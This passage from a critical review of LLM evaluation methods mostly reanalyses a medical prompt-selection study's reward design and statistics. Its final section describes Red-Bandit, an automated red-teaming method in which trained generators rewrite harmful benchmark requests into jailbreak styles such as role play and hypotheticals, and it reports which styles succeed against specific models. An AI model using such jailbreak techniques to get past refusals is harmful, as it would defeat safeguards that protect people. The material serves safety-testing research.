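| Knowledge questions | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | not used |
| Multiple choice | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | not used |
| Conversations | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

**Accuracy** on a multiple-choice question is 1 for the right option and 0 for any other. For open questions, it is the average of two measures of similarity to a reference answer, ROUGE-L and the cosine similarity of the two texts' embeddings. ROUGE-L is based on the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. Neither measures factual correctness. If the reference is "the drug lowers blood pressure" and the response is "the drug raises blood pressure", four of the five words match in order, so ROUGE-L is 0.8 even though the answer is dangerously wrong. The embeddings of the two sentences would probably also be close.

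**Safety** is 1 if the response contains none of a list of harmful patterns, and 0 otherwise. The paper's examples are advising self-medication, recommending doses without context, and dismissing the need to see a professional. A response that misses a heart attack can still score 1 if its language is polite and cautious.

**Terminology** is an F1 score, which combines precision and recall. The program finds medical terms by looking them up in a vocabulary of 132,751 entries, then compares the terms in the response with those in the user's input or the conversation so far. If the input has q terms, the response has n, and c appear in both, then

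F1 = 2c / (q + n).

The reference list probably doesn't include the whole vocabulary, although the paper's wording could mean that it does. If it did, a response with 20 medical terms would score about 0.0003, while the reported averages run from 0.07 to nearly 1.

This score rewards repeating the question's medical terms. If a question contains two, a response that repeats both and adds eight relevant new ones scores 2 × 2 / (2 + 10), or about 0.33. A response that repeats the two terms and adds none scores 1. If the correct answer is a medical term that the question doesn't contain, giving it lowers the score. The paper calls this component "terminology coverage", which suggests that it rewards a broad medical vocabulary, but the formula penalises one.

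**Relevance** applies only to conversations. It is the average of two scores. The first is the share of words in the patient's latest message, excluding common words, that recur in the response. The second is the similarity between the embeddings of the message and the response. So 40% of the conversation reward comes from components that favour echoing what came before.

The weights matter most for multiple choice, where terminology counts three times as much as choosing the right option. A response that gives only the correct letter, with no medical terms, earns 0.2 + 0.2 + 0 = 0.4. A wrong answer with a terminology score of 0.5 and no harmful pattern earns 0 + 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5. A terminology score that is higher by more than a third of a point outweighs a correct answer. This happened in the paper's tests of Chinese models, where MING-7B answered 11% of the exam questions correctly and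 earned an average reward of 0.501, while HuatuoGPT-o1-7B answered 65% correctly and earned 0.483.

Ding and colleagues justify the high weight by the importance of precise domain knowledge in exam questions, but the accuracy score already measures that knowledge more directly. They report setting the weights by a "validation grid search", which means trying many combinations and keeping the best. This search needs a standard other than the reward itself, because maximising a weighted average would put all the weight on the component with the highest score, which here is usually safety. The paper doesn't name that standard, and it describes training and test sets but no validation set.

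### What the decision process adds to a contextual bandit

Ding and colleagues model prompt selection as a Markov decision process. In the two single-turn tasks, however, the next state contains the next question in the dataset, regardless of which prompt the selector used on the current one. By the test given earlier, this is a contextual bandit.

The prompt does change the next state, because the state includes running averages that depend on earlier prompts. For example, a prompt that produces many matching terms raises the terminology average that the network receives next. But the target model never receives these averages, and they don't affect how it answers the next question or how the program scores that answer. If the state is written as (x, h), where x describes the question and h holds the averages, the reward depends only on x and the prompt. The best achievable future reward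 is therefore the same for every h, and the best prompt is still the one with the highest immediate reward.

The averages could help if someone applied the trained selector to a different target model, because a low safety average, for example, might suggest where that model is weak. A contextual bandit could also use this information. But a selector trained only on DeepSeek has had no chance to learn how to use it.

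Setting γ to 0 would turn the system into a contextual bandit. The value y would then equal the reward r, the network would learn to predict each prompt's reward, and the target network would be unnecessary. With a larger γ, the optimal choices stay the same but become harder to learn. If the average reward is 0.5, Q-values settle around 0.5 / (1 − γ), which is 5 for γ = 0.9 and 50 for γ = 0.99. On the multiple-choice questions, the average rewards of the five prompts with DeepSeek differ by at most 0.025. The network has to detect these differences on top of a much larger number shared by all five prompts.

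The next question also adds noise. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the network assigns a value of 5.1 to an easy next question and 4.9 to a hard one. Which question comes next then changes y by 0.18, several times the difference between prompts. Dietterich, Trimponias and Chen (2018), in *Discovering and Removing Exogenous State Variables and Rewards for Reinforcement Learning*, analysed a closely related problem, in which part of the reward is outside the learner's control. They showed that removing that part leaves the best policy unchanged and, under a condition on the variances, reduces the number of trials needed to evaluate a policy. If the noise is left in, Q-learning needs a very small learning rate.

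One theoretical result supports using the general method anyway. Zanette and Brunskill (2018), in *Problem Dependent Reinforcement Learning Bounds Which Can Identify Bandit Structure in MDPs*, designed an algorithm for general decision processes whose regret bound is smaller when the problem turns out to be a contextual bandit. With S contexts, A arms and T trials, the main term of the bound then grows like √(SAT), the best possible rate for a contextual bandit. On a general decision process with episodes of H steps, the main term is H times larger. An engineer who doesn't know which kind of problem she has could therefore use the general algorithm and lose little in the long run.

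That result doesn't carry over to the medical system. It concerns an algorithm that keeps a separate count for every context and explores with a carefully designed bonus, which a Q-network does not do. The bound also includes terms that hardly grow with T but are large from the start. With ten contexts, five arms and episodes of ten steps, these terms come to hundreds of thousands before constants are included, while the total reward from 1,400 training questions is at most 1,400. The evaluator also doesn't have to guess whether the next question depends on the prompt, since it is known not to.

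Conversations are a better candidate for a decision process, but a prompt may have little or no effect on later turns. The patients' messages come from recorded conversations, and the paper mentions no simulated patient, so the next message is presumably the same whatever the target model says. A prompt can then affect later turns only if the history includes the model's own responses rather than the recorded doctor's. The paper doesn't specify which it includes. If it includes the model's, an early explanation could improve a later response. It could also change the later terminology score, because the program adds terms from the history to the list it compares with the response. The conversations are also short. The safety averages for the 60 test conversations are all multiples of 1/283, which implies 283 graded responses, or fewer than five per conversation on average.

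One could test whether planning ahead helps by training the same network with γ = 0 and comparing the two, but Ding and colleagues don't report such a test.

### What the theorem proves

The paper also uses a theorem to argue for adaptive prompting. Let R(s, a) be the reward of prompt a in state s, and let J(π) be the average of R(s, π(s)) over the states in the data, where π is the policy. Using a fixed prompt is also a policy, so the best policy's J must be at least as high as the best fixed prompt's. According to the theorem, it is strictly higher if and only if no single prompt is best in every state.

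Choosing a prompt for each state can earn at least as much reward as the best fixed prompt, because the policy can keep that prompt and switch only in states where another earns more. For example, suppose half the questions are short and half are long. Prompt A earns 0.6 on short ones and 0.4 on long ones, and prompt B earns 0.5 on both. Either prompt alone averages 0.5, but using A for short questions and B for long ones averages 0.55.

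J averages a single reward per state over a fixed set of states, so it is the objective of a contextual bandit. The theorem therefore does not support framing the problem as a decision process.

The result is correct, but Ding and colleagues call it "a definitive theoretical mandate" for adaptive prompting in medical evaluation, which is far too strong. The guaranteed gain can be arbitrarily small. If a different prompt is better by 0.1 on one question in a thousand, the condition holds and the average gain is 0.0001. To show that medicine meets the condition, the paper contrasts recalling a drug fact, working through a difficult diagnosis and counselling a patient. These are largely differences between tasks, and each task has its own network. The gain therefore depends on how much the best prompt varies within a task, and whether the network's few features can predict which prompt is best.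 If prompt A is better on half of the questions with a given length and density, and prompt B is better by the same amount on the other half, a policy that uses only length and density gains nothing by switching.

### Why a learned policy can fall short

The theorem compares the best possible policies, but training may not find them. In one pass through the 1,400 multiple-choice questions, with prompts assigned evenly, each prompt is tried 280 times. If the policy treats four kinds of question differently, each prompt gets about 70 trials per kind. Rewards on this task have a standard deviation of about 0.2, so an average over 70 trials has a standard error of about 0.024, nearly as large as the gap between the best and worst prompts. More passes would help, because each question would appear with several prompts. But a policy that fits noise in the training data can easily do worse than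 a single well-chosen prompt.

Researchers in algorithm selection, who choose a solver for each instance of a hard computing problem, have a measure for this. Lindauer, van Rijn and Kotthoff (2018), in *The Algorithm Selection Competitions 2015 and 2017*, compare a selector with the single best solver and with an oracle that always picks the best solver for the instance. In terms of scores where higher is better, the remaining gap is

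(oracle − selector) / (oracle − single best).

This measure is 0 for a perfect selector and 1 for one that only matches the single best solver. A value above 1 means the selector does worse than that solver. *Automated Algorithm Selection* (2018), a survey, reports that leading selectors closed between 25% and 96% of the gap between the single best solver and a perfect selector. It says large gains require solvers that complement one another and quickly computed features that predict which solver will work. The theorem assumes a weak form of the first condition and omits the second.

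Choosing a language model for each question, known as routing, is a closer comparison. *LLMRouterBench* (2026) tested routing methods on 21 datasets with 33 models that complemented one another strongly, so the theorem's condition clearly held. Several recent methods, including commercial ones, still failed to reliably beat a simple baseline. *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (2026) lists the average scores:

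| How the benchmark picks a model | Average score | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform random draw | 48.79 | 1.81 |
| RouterDC, a learned router | 61.33 | 1.28 |
| Best single model for every question | 68.01 | 1 |
| Avengers, the best router listed | 71.94 | 0.83 |
| Oracle that knows every outcome | 91.64 | 0 |

RouterDC easily beat random choice but did worse than always using the best single model. Avengers closed only 17% of the gap to an oracle that knows the outcomes. Part of that gap may be impossible for any selector to close, since the oracle also gets credit for lucky answers. *The Routing Plateau* (2026) compared 21 routers and found that most reached about the same accuracy, far below the oracle's. The routers learned broadly what each model is good at but couldn't predict which model would succeed on a particular hard question. More training data, larger text encoders and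 end-to-end training added only 1.24 points on average.

Models may differ from each other more than five prompts for one model do, so the routers' numbers don't apply directly to choosing prompts. But these routers use the content of the question, while the medical network has little more than the question's length and density of terms. In the paper's tests, the trained selector earned a higher average reward than each of the five prompts alone. The theorem can't support the argument, so it has to rest on these tests.

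The theorem also applies to one target model at a time, since R(s, a) depends on how that model responds. Ding and colleagues trained the selector on DeepSeek and then used it on GPT-4.1, Gemini-2.0-flash and eight Chinese models. Of the five prompts, the physician-role prompt earned the lowest reward on the knowledge questions with DeepSeek and the highest with both GPT-4.1 and Gemini. *The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (2024), which compares medical models with general ones, selects prompts for each model separately for this reason. A policy learned only on DeepSeek may favour models that respond to prompts as DeepSeek does.

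### A higher reward is not a better measurement

The theorem holds for any reward, so it can't support the paper's claim that adaptive prompting makes the evaluation more precise and comprehensive. If the reward were the number of commas in a response, and no single prompt produced the most commas on every question, an adaptive policy would produce more commas than any fixed prompt. That wouldn't show that it measured medical ability better.

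A measurement is better the closer its score is to the estimand, the quantity the evaluator wants to know, but J doesn't include an estimand. Suppose an evaluator wants to know how safely a model answers patients who write their own questions, and the selector often picks the prompt that stresses avoiding risk. The safety score may well rise, but those patients won't add that prompt, so the score will be further from the one the evaluator wanted. If a hospital plans to deploy the model together with the selector, the adaptive score measures the right system, but only by word overlap, listed patterns and repeated vocabulary.

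## The medical study's results against fixed, random and rule-based prompting

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning-Driven Adaptive Prompting for Robust Medical LLM Evaluation*, Ding and colleagues found that their trained selector earned a higher average reward than every alternative they tested. However, most of the differences are small, and the test sets contain only 80 knowledge questions, 140 exam questions and 60 conversations.

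The main results are for GPT-4.1, with further results for Gemini-2.0-flash and for DeepSeek-V3, the selector's training model. Ding and colleagues compared four ways of choosing a prompt:

- The fixed baseline uses the physician-role prompt for every question.
- The random baseline draws one of the five prompts for each question.
- The rule-based method applies hand-written rules to the question's length and density of medical terms. Long questions full of terms get the step-by-step prompt, those with a very high density get the terminology prompt, short ones with few terms get the plain-language prompt, and the rest get the physician-role prompt.
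- The trained selector picks the prompt with the highest estimated value.

The knowledge and exam questions come from ApolloCorpora, which *Apollo* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) presented as training data for medical models. GPT-3.5 wrote the collection's textbook questions and reference answers from passages of text, and the collection's documentation, *Multilingual Medicine* (FreedomIntelligence, 2024), also describes them as generated. The accuracy score on knowledge questions therefore partly measures how closely a response resembles GPT-3.5's writing. The exam questions come from the public training sets of three Chinese benchmarks, so a target model may have seen them before, which is a bigger problem for comparing models than for comparing prompts on one model.

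### Results with GPT-4.1

| Task | Method | Reward | Accuracy | Safety | Terminology | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Fixed | 0.5293 | 0.4630 | 0.9500 | 0.1520 | – |
| Knowledge | Random | 0.5266 | 0.4543 | 0.9500 | 0.1858 | – |
| Knowledge | Rule-based | 0.5155 | 0.4438 | 0.9500 | 0.1487 | – |
| Knowledge | Selector | 0.5617 | 0.4788 | 1.0000 | 0.2654 | – |
| Exam | Fixed | 0.4784 | 0.6214 | 0.9857 | 0.2616 | – |
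| Exam | Random | 0.4808 | 0.6286 | 0.9857 | 0.2632 | – |
| Exam | Rule-based | 0.4706 | 0.6286 | 0.9786 | 0.2487 | – |
| Exam | Selector | 0.4913 | 0.6143 | 0.9857 | 0.2855 | – |
| Conversations | Fixed | 0.5925 | 0.3424 | 0.9117 | 0.6437 | 0.2316 |
| Conversations | Random | 0.5936 | 0.3349 | 0.9187 | 0.6485 | 0.2296 |
| Conversations | Rule-based | 0.5865 | 0.3340 | 0.9364 | 0.6083 | 0.2286 |
| Conversations | Selector | 0.6068 | 0.3338 | 0.9576 | 0.6570 | 0.2228 |

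Each row comes from a single run. Ding and colleagues report no significance tests, but they give the standard deviation of the reward across the test items, which is enough for rough tests. The standard errors, p-values, intervals and breakdowns below are new calculations from their published tables.

### Knowledge questions: a gain in three equal parts

With GPT-4.1, the selector's reward on knowledge questions was 0.0324 higher than the fixed prompt's. Multiplying each component's change by its weight divides the gain as follows:

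- accuracy: 0.7 × 0.0158 = 0.0111
- safety: 0.2 × 0.0500 = 0.0100
- terminology: 0.1 × 0.1134 = 0.0113

Accuracy has 70% of the weight in the reward but accounts for only a third of the gain. The paper's abstract highlights a 74.61% relative increase in terminology coverage, from 0.1520 to 0.2654, which adds about 0.01 to the reward.

If the two sets of rewards were independent, the standard error of the gain would be

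√(0.0960² / 80 + 0.1042² / 80) ≈ 0.016,

where 0.0960 and 0.1042 are the two standard deviations. The gain is about two standard errors, with a 95% interval from 0.001 to 0.063. This is borderline evidence, and intervals of this kind tend to be too narrow on small test sets. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tests with right-or-wrong scores and found that nominal 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time with 100 questions.

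The safety score rose from 0.95 (76 safe answers out of 80) to 1 (all 80). Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small counts, gives a two-sided p-value of about 0.12. Bowyer and colleagues point out that this test is overly cautious with small samples, and they recommend a Bayesian comparison that starts with every possible safety rate equally likely. That comparison gives a probability of about 97% that the selector's true safety rate is higher than the fixed prompt's.

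Comparing the answers question by question doesn't establish that the selector is safer. The selector gave no unsafe answers, so the two methods must have differed in safety on exactly four questions, all in the selector's favour. If neither method were safer, the probability of all four differences favouring the same method would be 2 × (1/2)⁴, or 0.125.

A perfect score can also look more certain than it is, because the usual formula gives it a standard error of zero. For 80 safe answers out of 80, the Bayesian interval is about 95.5% to almost 100%. The true rate of unsafe answers could therefore still be more than 4%, even if only the paper's own list of harmful patterns is used to identify them.

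On the other two target models, the selector produced one more safe answer than the fixed prompt with Gemini (76 against 75) and 13 more with DeepSeek (77 against 64). Chance is unlikely to explain the DeepSeek gain (p ≈ 0.004), but choosing prompts at random also did much better than the fixed prompt there, with 73 safe answers.

### Exam questions: more matching terms, one fewer correct answer

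On the exam questions with GPT-4.1, the selector's reward was 0.013 higher than the fixed prompt's, with an unpaired standard error of 0.024 and a 95% interval from −0.033 to 0.059. The terminology prompt used alone had a reward of 0.4855, only 0.006 below the selector's.

Terminology added 0.0143, which was more than the whole gain. Safety didn't change, and accuracy subtracted 0.0014 because GPT-4.1 answered 86 questions correctly instead of 87. It answered 88 correctly with both random and rule-based prompting. All four methods would give an evaluator almost the same result for how well GPT-4.1 does on these exams.

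A paired test could detect a smaller gain, because it compares the two rewards on each question and so removes the effect of some questions being harder than others. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error of a paired difference as

√(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2ρ · SE_A · SE_B),

where SE_A and SE_B are the standard errors of the two averages and ρ is the correlation between the two methods' scores across questions. Both standard errors here are about 0.017, so the formula reduces to roughly 0.024 × √(1 − ρ). With a correlation of 0.5, the standard error would still be 0.017, larger than the gain. The gain would reach significance at the 5% level only with a correlation of at least 0.92. For the lead over the terminology prompt, the correlation would have to be about 0.98, assuming a similar standard deviation.

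Correlations that high seem unlikely if the two methods often used different prompts, since even the same prompt can produce different answers when repeated. They are more plausible if the selector mostly chose the physician-role prompt, which the fixed baseline uses. The paper doesn't report how often the selector chose each prompt. It also doesn't report rewards for individual questions, so readers can't run the paired test. Pairing would probably strengthen the result for the knowledge questions. With a correlation of 0.5, the gain on those questions would be 2.9 standard errors.

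Asking each question several times would also help. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) distinguishes noise due to the choice of test questions from noise in a model's answers to the same question. Averaging several answers reduces only the second kind, but that kind is usually larger in paired comparisons of language models. On HumanEval, a programming test with 164 problems, a typical pair of models must differ by 11 points for an unpaired test to detect the difference. Pairing lowers this to 8 points, and pairing with repeated answers lowers it to between 2 and 4. Wang studied only correctness scores, so the benefit could differ for a reward that consists mostly of matching terms.

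The other remedy is a larger test. By Miller's sample-size formula, an evaluator needs about 1,800 exam questions for an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of 0.013, if the correlation is 0.5. ApolloCorpora could supply them, since it contains more than 577,000 exam exercises in four languages. Evaluators would still have to train several selectors from different random starting points to learn how much the result depends on one training run, because adding questions or answers can't measure that.

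### Conversations: fewer flagged responses

In the conversations, the selector's reward with GPT-4.1 was 0.0143 higher than the fixed prompt's, and 0.0138 of this gain came from safety. The number of responses with a listed harmful pattern fell from 25 to 12 out of 283. Terminology scores rose slightly, while accuracy and relevance scores fell slightly.

Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of about 0.04 for the drop in flagged responses, assuming all 283 responses are independent. That assumption fails because several responses come from the same conversation, and a patient who keeps asking about doses can produce several flagged responses in a row. Miller recommends clustered standard errors for such data, which account for correlation between related items. On three benchmarks with grouped questions, these were 10%, 88% and 205% larger than the ordinary standard errors. An increase of about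 13% would make the safety result non-significant in an unpaired test. A paired analysis could reduce the standard error.

A statistician could also fit a mixed-effects model, which gives every conversation its own offset. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) uses this approach and recommends checking it against Miller's formula, since the two can disagree when scores are more closely related within some groups than within others. Both methods need the individual scores.

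### The selector came first in all nine comparisons

The selector had the highest average reward for every combination of three target models and three tasks. The standard errors in the next table are unpaired, and those for conversations treat all responses as independent.

| Target model | Task | Gain over fixed prompt | Standard error | Gain over best single prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | Knowledge | 0.084 | 0.017 | 0.031 |
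| DeepSeek-V3 | Exam | 0.013 | 0.023 | 0.002 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Conversations | 0.007 | 0.011 | 0.007 |
| GPT-4.1 | Knowledge | 0.032 | 0.016 | 0.032 |
| GPT-4.1 | Exam | 0.013 | 0.024 | 0.006 |
| GPT-4.1 | Conversations | 0.014 | 0.009 | 0.014 |
| Gemini-2.0-flash | Knowledge | 0.038 | 0.017 | 0.038 |
| Gemini-2.0-flash | Exam | 0.026 | 0.016 | 0.005 |
| Gemini-2.0-flash | Conversations | 0.020 | 0.010 | 0.020 |

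This consistency is the best evidence in the selector's favour. The nine results aren't independent, because they share three test sets and three trained networks. The study compared eight methods: the selector, the five single prompts, random choice and the rules. If all eight were equally good and each task counted only once, the selector would have a 1 in 512 chance of coming first on all three tasks.

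The selector achieved gains on GPT-4.1 and Gemini without training on either model. Choosing prompts by question does not guarantee a gain, since the rule-based method earned less reward than the fixed prompt in seven of the nine comparisons. The rules used two of the selector's features but were not trained on the reward, so the selector's advantage over them probably came from training.

The size of the selector's gain depends heavily on which fixed prompt it is compared with. On DeepSeek's knowledge questions, where the physician-role prompt did worst, switching to the plain-language prompt for every question would have raised the reward from 0.4554 to 0.5080, which is 63% of the selector's gain. The comparison with the best single prompt slightly understates the selector's advantage, because that prompt was picked using the same test questions and its score is probably somewhat inflated.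 Still, Ding and colleagues overstate the result when they call these comparisons "unequivocal evidence" that the selector beats every single prompt, since its lead over the best one on the exam questions was between 0.002 and 0.006.

On the exam questions, the selector led to the same number of safe answers as the fixed prompt with GPT-4.1 and Gemini, and to fewer with DeepSeek (132 instead of 135). The paper's claim that the selector significantly improved safety across all tasks is therefore wrong for these questions.

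### The random baseline doesn't match the single prompts

Choosing uniformly at random among five prompts should, on average, earn the mean of their rewards. Chance differences in the draws and in the target model's answers will shift the result of a single run slightly. The paper reports the rewards for single prompts and for random choice, so readers can compare them.

| Target model | Task | Mean of the five prompts | Reported random reward | Difference |
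|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | Knowledge | 0.481 | 0.450 | −0.031 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Exam | 0.460 | 0.470 | +0.009 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Conversations | 0.563 | 0.577 | +0.014 |
| GPT-4.1 | Knowledge | 0.458 | 0.527 | +0.069 |
| GPT-4.1 | Exam | 0.464 | 0.481 | +0.017 |
| GPT-4.1 | Conversations | 0.571 | 0.594 | +0.022 |
| Gemini-2.0-flash | Knowledge | 0.438 | 0.485 | +0.047 |
| Gemini-2.0-flash | Exam | 0.443 | 0.443 | −0.001 |
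| Gemini-2.0-flash | Conversations | 0.576 | 0.593 | +0.016 |

The exam differences are no larger than one would expect by chance. But the largest difference, for GPT-4.1 on knowledge questions, is about six times the standard error of the random reward, so chance alone is a very poor explanation for it, although it could have contributed.

The draws may also not have been uniform, since the paper says only that the method picks randomly from the pool. But the physician-role prompt scored 0.529 on these questions and the other four averaged 0.440, so the method would have to pick the physician-role prompt about 97% of the time to average 0.527.

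The runs may also have differed in conditions such as the model version behind the API, the limit on response length, or the version of the scoring program. The physician-role rewards are identical in the main results and in the comparison of single prompts, which would happen if Ding and colleagues reused those results and ran the other four prompts later. The wording of the prompts could also have changed between the two experiments, or one of the tables could contain a mistake.

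The standard deviations are another possible sign of different conditions. On the exam questions, the rule-based rewards had a standard deviation of 0.132 with DeepSeek and 0.140 with GPT-4.1, while the other three methods' values were all between 0.19 and 0.20. With Gemini, all four values were between 0.12 and 0.14. The rules use the physician-role prompt when no other rule applies, so their rewards should vary about as much as the fixed baseline's unless the other rules applied often. A difference in the scoring program is one possible cause of this pattern.

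The published tables don't contain enough information to confirm any of these explanations. The discrepancy of 0.069 matters because it is nearly twice the selector's largest lead over the best single prompt. If conditions varied between runs, some of the selector's leads could come from that variation. Ding and colleagues could rule this out by running all the methods on each question in the same session, with one version of the scorer.

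### How a model with 16 correct answers came second

Ding and colleagues also used the selector to compare eight more models, four of them trained for medicine. They ran no baselines on these models, so we can't tell from the results whether the selector helped, but we can see what kind of ranking the reward produces. The last column below shows the exam reward recalculated with the weights the paper uses for knowledge questions.

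| Model | Correct out of 140 | Terminology | Reported reward | Reward with knowledge-question weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taiyi-LLM | 51 | 0.399 | 0.509 | 0.492 |
| MING-7B | 16 | 0.466 | 0.501 | 0.325 |
| HuatuoGPT-o1-7B | 91 | 0.260 | 0.483 | 0.678 |
| PULSE-7bv5 | 44 | 0.341 | 0.466 | 0.453 |
| MiniCPM3-4B | 60 | 0.284 | 0.455 | 0.527 |
| llama-3-chinese-8b | 49 | 0.308 | 0.453 | 0.474 |
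| Yi-1.5-9B | 75 | 0.249 | 0.449 | 0.593 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Qwen3-8B | 50 | 0.245 | 0.417 | 0.473 |

MING-7B ranks above HuatuoGPT-o1-7B because terminology has a large weight in the score. HuatuoGPT's advantage in accuracy added 0.2 × 0.536, or 0.107, while MING-7B's advantage in terminology added 0.6 × 0.206, or 0.124. MING-7B was also slightly ahead on safety. It also ranks above GPT-4.1, which answered 86 questions correctly but scored 0.491 with the same selector.

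A small change in the weights would reverse the order of these two models. If the safety weight stays at 0.2, HuatuoGPT ranks higher whenever the terminology weight is below about 0.58, and the paper uses 0.6. With the knowledge-question weights, HuatuoGPT moves to first place and MING-7B to last.

MING-7B's accuracy is suspiciously low, since random guessing among five options would get about 28 questions right. The program may be missing many of the model's answers, as probably happened with GPT-4o mini on the logic task. MING-7B would then be more accurate than its score suggests, but its second place would still come from matching terms.

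Reward and accuracy conflict just as clearly in the conversations. The three models with the highest rewards, MiniCPM3-4B, llama-3-chinese-8b and HuatuoGPT-o1-7B, had the three lowest accuracy scores. Their terminology scores were between 0.958 and 0.997, compared with 0.657 for GPT-4.1. Scores that close to 1 mean nearly every response contained almost exactly the same medical terms as the text it was compared with, which is hard to do while giving new advice.

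The relevance scores, which partly count words repeated from the patient's message, also fall into two groups. Three of the eight models scored between 0.21 and 0.24, as GPT-4.1 did, and the other five scored between 0.62 and 0.70. This may be because the program scored the patient's message along with the response for some models. That would raise the relevance and terminology scores, and the extra text could lower the similarity to the reference answer. The paper doesn't discuss the gap.

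Ding and colleagues acknowledge that using only five hand-written prompts limits what the selector can achieve, and that its performance in rare or unfamiliar medical situations is untested. They also describe the reward as a proxy for human judgement that may miss empathy, ethical considerations and the flow of a conversation, and they propose adding human feedback. A more basic problem appears in the exam results, where the reward conflicts with the answer key.

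## Red-Bandit: choosing among ten attack styles in safety tests

*Red-Bandit* (Ziakas, Loo and colleagues, 2025) uses a plain bandit to search for the worst case in a safety test. The bandit's ten arms are attack styles, such as slang, role play and historical scenarios. Each style has its own prompt generator, a language model that rewrites a harmful benchmark request in that style.

Red-Bandit first trains ten prompt generators, one per attack style, without using the target model. Each generator is the open model Mistral-7B with its own small set of additional weights, trained by reinforcement learning. For each request, a generator writes a group of eight prompts. The safety classifier Llama Guard scores a prompt 1 if it classifies the prompt as unsafe and 0 otherwise, and training reinforces the prompts that score above their group's average.

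During the test, a bandit picks an attack style, that style's generator writes a prompt, and the target model responds. A smaller version of Llama Guard then judges the response, and the bandit gets a reward of 1 if the verdict is "unsafe". Red-Bandit tests two bandit algorithms, UCB1 and ε-greedy with ε = 0.1.

The main benchmark, AdvBench, has 520 harmful requests, and the researchers kept 104 of them for testing. They count a response as a success if it contains none of the phrases on a list of typical refusals. Because this check doesn't use Llama Guard, the bandit can't raise its reported success rate just by exploiting Llama Guard's mistakes. But it may settle on a style that scores well with Llama Guard and less well on the refusal list.

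### Rewarding the prompt, the response or both

Rewarding prompts for looking unsafe seems odd, since a target model may refuse a plainly harmful prompt. In a separate experiment, Ziakas and colleagues compared this reward with a reward for unsafe responses from the target model, and with an equal mix of the two. They allowed up to 20 attempts at each of 200 requests from another benchmark, HarmBench.

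| What earns the reward | Success on Llama-3.1-8B | Success on Qwen3-8B | Training time | GPU memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe prompt | 56.0% | 82.0% | 24 hours | 67.8 GB |
| Unsafe response | 46.0% | 76.0% | 42 hours | 72.5 GB |
| Both | 58.5% | 77.5% | 40 hours | 72.5 GB |

With 200 requests, the standard error of a difference is 4 to 5 points, so the mix's lead on Llama could easily be due to chance. The prompt reward's lead over the response reward is about 2 standard errors on Llama and 1.5 on Qwen. Some of the test requests appeared in the training data, which may have raised all the scores. The prompt reward, which takes the least compute, did at least as well as the others within the precision of this test. Its prompts were also slightly more varied.

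The response reward takes more compute because the target model must answer every training prompt. It may also provide less training signal. If the target model refuses all eight prompts in a group, they all score 0, so none is above average and the generator learns nothing from that request.

The prompt reward also helps with measurement because it doesn't fit the generators to any target model, so an evaluator can use the same ten on every model. Only the bandit adapts to the target, so its contribution is worth measuring separately.

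### What the bandit adds

Ziakas and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B with and without each part of the method. Without the bandit, the program drew styles uniformly at random. The percentages are success rates on the first attempt.

| Generators | Random choice of style | ε-greedy choice | Gain from the bandit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 38.5% | 50.9% | 12.4 points |
| Trained | 55.8% | 58.7% | 2.9 points |

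These percentages match 40, 53, 58 and 61 successes out of 104, after rounding. The reported evenness of the random picks also suggests a test of this size. It was 0.98 on a scale where 1 means all ten styles were used equally, which is the expected value for 104 random picks. With ten times as many picks, it would be about 0.998.

So the bandit probably added 13 successes with untrained generators and three with trained ones. The unpaired standard error of each gain is about 7 points. With trained generators, the 95% interval for the bandit's gain runs from about −11 to 16 points, so the test can't show whether the bandit helped. With untrained generators, the gain is 1.8 standard errors, which is suggestive. The evidence that training the generators helped is stronger, with a gain of 17.3 points under random choice, or 2.5 standard errors. These calculations leave out the variation between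 runs of the bandit, which depends on its early picks.

Even the finding that the bandit adds more to untrained generators is uncertain, because the two gains differ by 9.6 points with a standard error of 9.7. But there is a good reason to expect it. Let μ* be the success rate of the best style and μ̄ the average over all ten. Random choice earns μ̄. An ε-greedy bandit that already knows the best style earns 0.9μ* + 0.1μ̄, so the most it can gain is

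0.9 · (μ* − μ̄).

Training that mainly improves the weak styles reduces how much a bandit can help. Suppose half of the untrained styles succeed 20% of the time and the other half 60%. The average is 40%, and a perfect bandit gains 18 points. If training raises the weak styles to 50% and leaves the strong ones at 60%, the average becomes 55% and the largest possible gain falls to 4.5 points. Ziakas and colleagues don't report the success rates by style that would show whether this happened.

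The bandit also has few attempts to learn from. If it divides the 104 first attempts evenly, each style gets about ten, and the standard error of a style's success rate is about 15 percentage points. As in FormatSpread's test, UCB's bonus is still so large at the end (about 0.94 here) that UCB chooses almost evenly among the styles. This may explain why ε-greedy had higher first-attempt success than UCB on five of the six target models in the main AdvBench tests.

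The main results allow ten attempts per request, but the ablation covers only the first. Variety matters more over ten attempts, because a request that fails in one style may succeed in another. On GPT-4o, UCB succeeded on 93.3% of requests within ten attempts and ε-greedy on 85.6%, although ε-greedy had done better on the first attempt. Choosing styles at random gives the most variety, so with trained generators it might match or beat both rules. Variety may not require named styles, since *MT-JailBench* (2026) found that repeated random sampling within a single strategy could cover a wide range of attacks.

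The gain from training may also shrink on unfamiliar requests. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026), reinforcement learning raised a generator's success rate from 34% to 85% on the kinds of goals it had trained on, but only from 21% to 29% on new ones. Red-Bandit's ablation took its training and test requests from the same benchmark.

### Can the bandit's choices diagnose a weakness?

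Ziakas and colleagues suggest that evaluators can use the bandit to diagnose a target model's weaknesses, since the styles it picks most often should be the ones the model is most vulnerable to. They report how often each rule picked each style in the tests with ten attempts per request.

| Target model | UCB's most frequent style | ε-greedy's most frequent style | UCB's share for ε-greedy's favourite |
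|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | hypotheticals (17.2%) | hypotheticals (75.7%) | 17.2% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | historical scenarios (34.7%) | uncommon dialects (71.3%) | 10.3% |
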